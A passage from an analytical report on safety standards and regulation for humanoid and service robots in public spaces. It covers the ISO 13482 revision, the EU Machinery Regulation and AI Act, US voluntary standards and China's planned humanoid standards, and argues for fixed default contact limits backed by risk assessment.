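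ISO 25874 might eventually reduce such inconsistencies. It is a type B standard, which covers one aspect of safety across many machines, while a type C standard covers a particular kind of machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes service robots as usable by people of any age or ability, a much wider group than the healthy adults on whom the current limits are based. But the draft excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, as well as the lifting of people.

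New contact limits could come from another part of the committee, where ISO lists a working group on biomechanical data and methods for validating physical contact between people and robots. ISO published a specification for measuring contact force and pressure in collaborative industrial applications in 2023, but there is no agreement on how much force and pressure a child or a frail adult can tolerate.

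### The revision of ISO 13482

The current ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, machines that physically assist their wearer or user, and machines that carry people. Its revision extends to service robots in personal and commercial use, but not to medical ones. A humanoid that helps someone stand could therefore come under ISO 13482 in a private home and under medical-device rules in a hospital.

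ISO had still not published the revision in September 2026. In June, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* showed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval, and ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published or sent to a final vote in July. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on 21 September that the revision was still in final approval and that ISO 25785-1 had no publication date.

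The testing company Intertek's page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026". A catalogue entry for the European version gave 22 March 2026 as its publication date while still marking it as unpublished. A buyer who sees the new standard in a brochure should therefore ask which version the maker tested the robot against.

The committee has considered more than injury. The table of contents of the 2024 draft, reproduced on a page for the service robot standard, lists separate clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots. The clause on awareness could help prevent frights like the one in Macao.

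The clause on physical contact takes up about a page of the 124-page draft. The annexes include examples of how to test a robot's braking distance and its ability to board a lift, but they give no limits for contact with people. The committee may have changed the text since 2024.

The draft gives more detail on how reliable a robot's safety functions must be. The maker estimates how severe an injury could be, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it, and these estimates determine the required reliability. At performance level d, a common grade for robots, a safety function may fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. If 10,000 robots each ran for 1,000 hours a year, they would have one to ten dangerous failures a year in total.

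This method does not determine what the function should enforce, so a certificate of reliability is not evidence that a force limit is acceptable. If the maker sets the limit at 140 newtons, a highly reliable controller will enforce that limit even if the robot touches a child who finds 50 newtons painful.

In July 2026 ISO published ISO 18646-5, on the locomotion of legged service robots. It gives performance criteria and test methods that can help buyers compare how well robots walk, but it does not set safety requirements for walking among people.

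### The EU Machinery Regulation

SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, considers humanoids generally to be machinery under EU law. That makes Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, the most important binding text for them in Europe. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. One reason for the change was the growing number of robots that work directly with people, according to the Commission's analysis on the French Senate's website.

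The regulation states what a maker must achieve, mostly without saying how. Its main requirements on contact are in Annex III:

- **Moving parts.** The maker must prevent contact that could lead to accidents, or fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. Measures against dangerous contact and psychological stress must suit the situation, whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it.
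- **Ergonomics.** The maker must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it plans to do and why.
- **Self-evolving behaviour.** The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

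These requirements go further than a force limit, so a maker could not dismiss the fright in Macao merely because the robot never touched the woman. But the regulation gives no measure of stress, so the maker must decide what evidence is good enough. The duty to explain planned actions protects only operators, meaning people who install, run, maintain or move the machine, and not a shopper whom the robot walks towards.

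The rule about a defined task is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the maker defines the task as "household help", almost any movement fits and the rule achieves little. An inspector can check whether the robot stays within its tasks if the maker lists them specifically, such as folding towels and loading the dishwasher. Requiring a specific list protects people better and fits the previous section's proposal to allow contact only in tested tasks.

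It is also debatable which learned controllers count as self-evolving. A network that keeps learning in the customer's home clearly does, but many networks stop learning before sale and change only when the maker sends an update. An update can change the robot's behaviour just as much as learning in the home can, so a maker who argued that such a network does not evolve by itself would have a poor reason for escaping the rule.

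The definition affects who assesses the robot. An independent body must assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, but makers can assess most other machinery themselves. A humanoid might therefore avoid independent assessment if a learned controller chooses its movements and a conventional safety controller limits its speed and torque. Keeping the safety functions simple is good engineering, but it may mean that no independent body examines whether the learned controller touches people in the wrong place.

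*Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation by INRS, France's institute for workplace safety, lists further requirements for machines that move around by themselves. Broadly, these machines must work inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles that they could endanger. A robot show could meet this requirement with a barrier, while a humanoid walking through the audience would depend on its sensors.

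Harmonised standards normally fill in the details of the regulation. If a maker follows one that the European Commission has listed, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The draft of ISO 13482 contains an annex linking it to the regulation, so the committee evidently hopes it will become a harmonised standard. But no harmonised standard yet fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid, as Le Fil Robotique points out. Makers can still sell one, but they have to justify their own safety solutions.

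This may favour confident makers over careful ones. INRS's *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) warns that companies already sell autonomous machines they have declared compliant, although the technology is not fully mature. It includes humanoids among the machines with this advanced automation. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, an article in the Oslo Law Review, calls the regulation a limited and conservative response to the European Parliament's 2017 request for a law on smart robots.

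The regulation also mainly governs the product rather than how venues use it. A compliant robot can still hurt someone if a rental company removes the barrier or lets an untrained employee steer it. Workplace law, local permits and the general duty of care have to cover those decisions.

### The AI Act and product liability

The EU has changed the timetable of its AI Act, but this does not postpone the Machinery Regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under listed EU laws, including those on machinery. The Act requires risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk systems. These requirements could help investigators find out why a robot grabbed someone, but the Act sets no limits on physical contact.

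A new Product Liability Directive also applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and allows claims for medically recognised damage to psychological health. If a robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm someone suffered, the court presumes the product was defective. Someone left with lasting anxiety after a robot cornered them might therefore have a claim, which the requirement on psychological stress could support. The directive would not cover humiliation that caused no illness.

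### Voluntary standards in the United States

The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards and general law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous product, but it does not usually approve products before sale. Employers must protect their workers from recognised serious hazards, even if no specific rule mentions robots. Neither the recall power nor the employers' duty sets an advance limit on how hard a robot may press on a customer's shoulder.

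American standards, like ISO's, treat industry and the public separately. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on a standard under which companies that use mobile robots in manufacturing must manage risks and train employees, among other duties. Training is a reasonable safeguard in a factory, but a robot's owner cannot train everyone who walks past it in an airport. UL 3300, a safety standard for consumer and commercial robots, is more relevant to robots among the public because it covers service, education and entertainment robots.

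Industry would like to keep this approach. Le Fil Robotique summarises a video in which Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, asked policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Agility has a commercial interest in this outcome. Johnson's position is more convincing for warehouses, where customers can require a standard by contract, than for public places, where bystanders have no such contract.

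### China's plan for 100 standards

China is planning standards specifically for humanoids. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that the industry ministry presented a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI on 28 February 2026. The system is a framework for standards that committees should write, so the individual standards may not exist yet.

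The ministry then opened a draft guideline for public comment from 25 August to 23 September. It proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover testing, safety governance, ethical requirements and social impact assessments. Xinhua's account mentions no limits on contact with the public.

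The draft calls for each humanoid to have a unique identifier under common coding rules. After an incident, a bystander who could photograph or scan this code would have a better chance of finding the owner and the operating records, though the public would need a way to look up who is responsible. The code would not prevent the contact, but it would solve a practical problem that force limits do not address.

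Humanoids may be widely deployed before these standards are ready. Xinhua reports that a government programme launched in June aims to make it possible to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, two years before the target date for the standards. The standards the public needs most urgently, such as minimum distances at shows and a reliable way to stop the robot, should therefore come first.

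### Standards for psychological and ethical harm

The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm, which it defines broadly as harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. Its examples include anxiety, embarrassment and humiliation. Designers identify a possible harm, judge the risk and look for ways to reduce it, much as they would with a physical hazard such as a sharp edge.

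A designer using this method for a remote-controlled humanoid might identify the risk that an operator gropes someone. The software could block deliberate contact with intimate parts of the body, record who was in control and make the robot back away when someone objects. The designer would then assess the remaining risks, such as sexual gestures that touch nobody. The guide therefore brings some dignitary harms into the design process, before a court considers battery or bodily integrity. But it is guidance, and it sets no threshold for acceptable risk of humiliation.

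*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of an American-led study group at IEEE, an international engineering association. The group identifies three gaps in current standards: classifying humanoids by risk, testing their stability, and guiding their physical and psychological interaction with different groups of people.

The group's main worry about interaction is that a human-like body encourages people to trust the robot too much. They may assume that it understands their feelings or can do more than it can. When a robot helps care for children or older people, this trust could lead to emotional dependence, or to harm when the robot fails.

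The group also expects future humanoids to hold people, for example when helping them out of bed, and notes that this goes beyond the existing standard for collaborative robots. It found that humanoids weigh 66 kilograms on average and that all but two makers cover them in hard materials. It concludes that robots need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people, though the shows in China and elsewhere have already done so without one.

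Prather and Keller propose that ASTM, another standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. This division is sensible if the organisations use the same definitions. Otherwise a robot could pass an ASTM test for gentle contact that does little to show whether it meets the threshold ISO eventually chooses.

Work on social touch is at an even earlier stage. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* invites experts to help define common terms and technical specifications for touch, personal space, gaze and other social behaviour. Experts can describe how people usually touch each other, but the working group would also need to hear from people who dislike being touched.

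### Missing limits and missing bystanders

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, says the revision of ISO 13482 is too vague. He objects that it covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement (IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, 2026).

His complaint about limits is the strongest. Two makers could assess the same robot arm, choose limits of 20 and 140 newtons, and both claim to have followed the standard. The complaint about tests seems too broad, since the 2024 draft has verification clauses for most hazards and the examples for braking and lifts. Governments are responsible for enforcement, because ISO cannot inspect a shop or recall a robot. But a vague standard makes enforcement harder, since an inspector cannot easily show that a maker has broken it.

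In a 2021 article on ISO 13482, Salvini and colleagues argue that the standard's 2014 edition treats public spaces as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices, and that it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They name three important differences: crowds, social norms about distance, and people who misbehave towards robots.

Keeping a safe separation from people can be impractical in a crowd, even if it works elsewhere. The walking humanoid in the earlier example needs about 3.8 metres to stop in time. A circle with that radius covers about 45 square metres and would contain more than 20 people in a fairly loose crowd of one person per two square metres. In such a crowd, the robot would have to stand still or give up separation as its main protection.

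People's misbehaviour around robots also needs a different response in public. A family can learn not to climb on its robot, but in Linyi, children the operator had never met crossed the cordon to touch one. If a maker excludes such behaviour from its risk assessment as misuse, it protects only people who follow the rules. The assessment should include it because children predictably run towards robots.

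The revision addresses some of this criticism. It explicitly includes commercial robots, and the 2024 draft has clauses on people's awareness of robots and protection against unauthorised use. However, none of the draft's headings mentions crowds, and a clause on awareness does little to protect someone who isn't looking at the robot.

Whoever writes or applies such a standard decides whose reactions count as normal. A company that tests for mental stress with 30 healthy volunteers who like technology may conclude that a robot approaching from behind is harmless, but people with poor hearing, a fear of machines or a history of assault might react very differently. Numerical limits involve the same choice, as the Mainz pain thresholds show, but a published table at least lets critics see which people the researchers measured.

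### Fixed numbers or flexible risk assessment

The case for flexible risk assessment is stronger than Lee suggests. No single limit suits both a robot that gives directions in a station and one that has to hold up a falling patient. A risk assessment can take account of the person, the task and the danger of doing nothing.

Numerical limits in standards also go out of date. The contact limits in ISO 10218 still date from 2016, despite the later Fraunhofer results. The revision of ISO 13482 shows how slowly committees can work, since the previous edition is now 12 years old. If ISO set limits for children today, it would have to rely on sparse data, and manufacturers might defend those limits for a decade because the standard allowed them.

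Some rules, such as withdrawing after a refusal, cannot be expressed as numbers. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer examined standards or social and ethical questions. Waiting for numerical thresholds for humiliation or fear would therefore delay useful rules, perhaps indefinitely.

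Risk assessment can also continue after the sale. Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that trust should depend on a company showing how it learns from failures. He said humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in having systems to do this. A rule could require makers to record unwanted contact, investigate it and correct every affected robot. This would catch problems that nobody foresaw when the committee set its limits.

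But flexibility gives a lot of power to the company that profits from a favourable assessment. It also costs money, and while a large maker can hire specialists, the park manager who told 中国新闻周刊 that operators do not know what counts as compliance needs an answer he can apply right away. Simple limits also benefit bystanders, who never see the maker's assessment and cannot negotiate over it.

The better approach is to set fixed defaults for strangers and require a risk assessment for anything beyond them. A standard could ban robots from initiating deliberate contact, set low limits for accidental contact, and specify how to measure that contact. A maker that wanted its robot to help people stand would have to justify higher limits for that task and those users, publish the results of its assessment, and have an independent body check them.

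The default limits would be provisional. The committee could base them on the lowest credible pain data, add a further margin for children, and set a date for reviewing the limits. Some robots would be slower than necessary until better data arrived, but this is acceptable in a shopping centre, where a robot that takes an extra minute to deliver a parcel does little harm.
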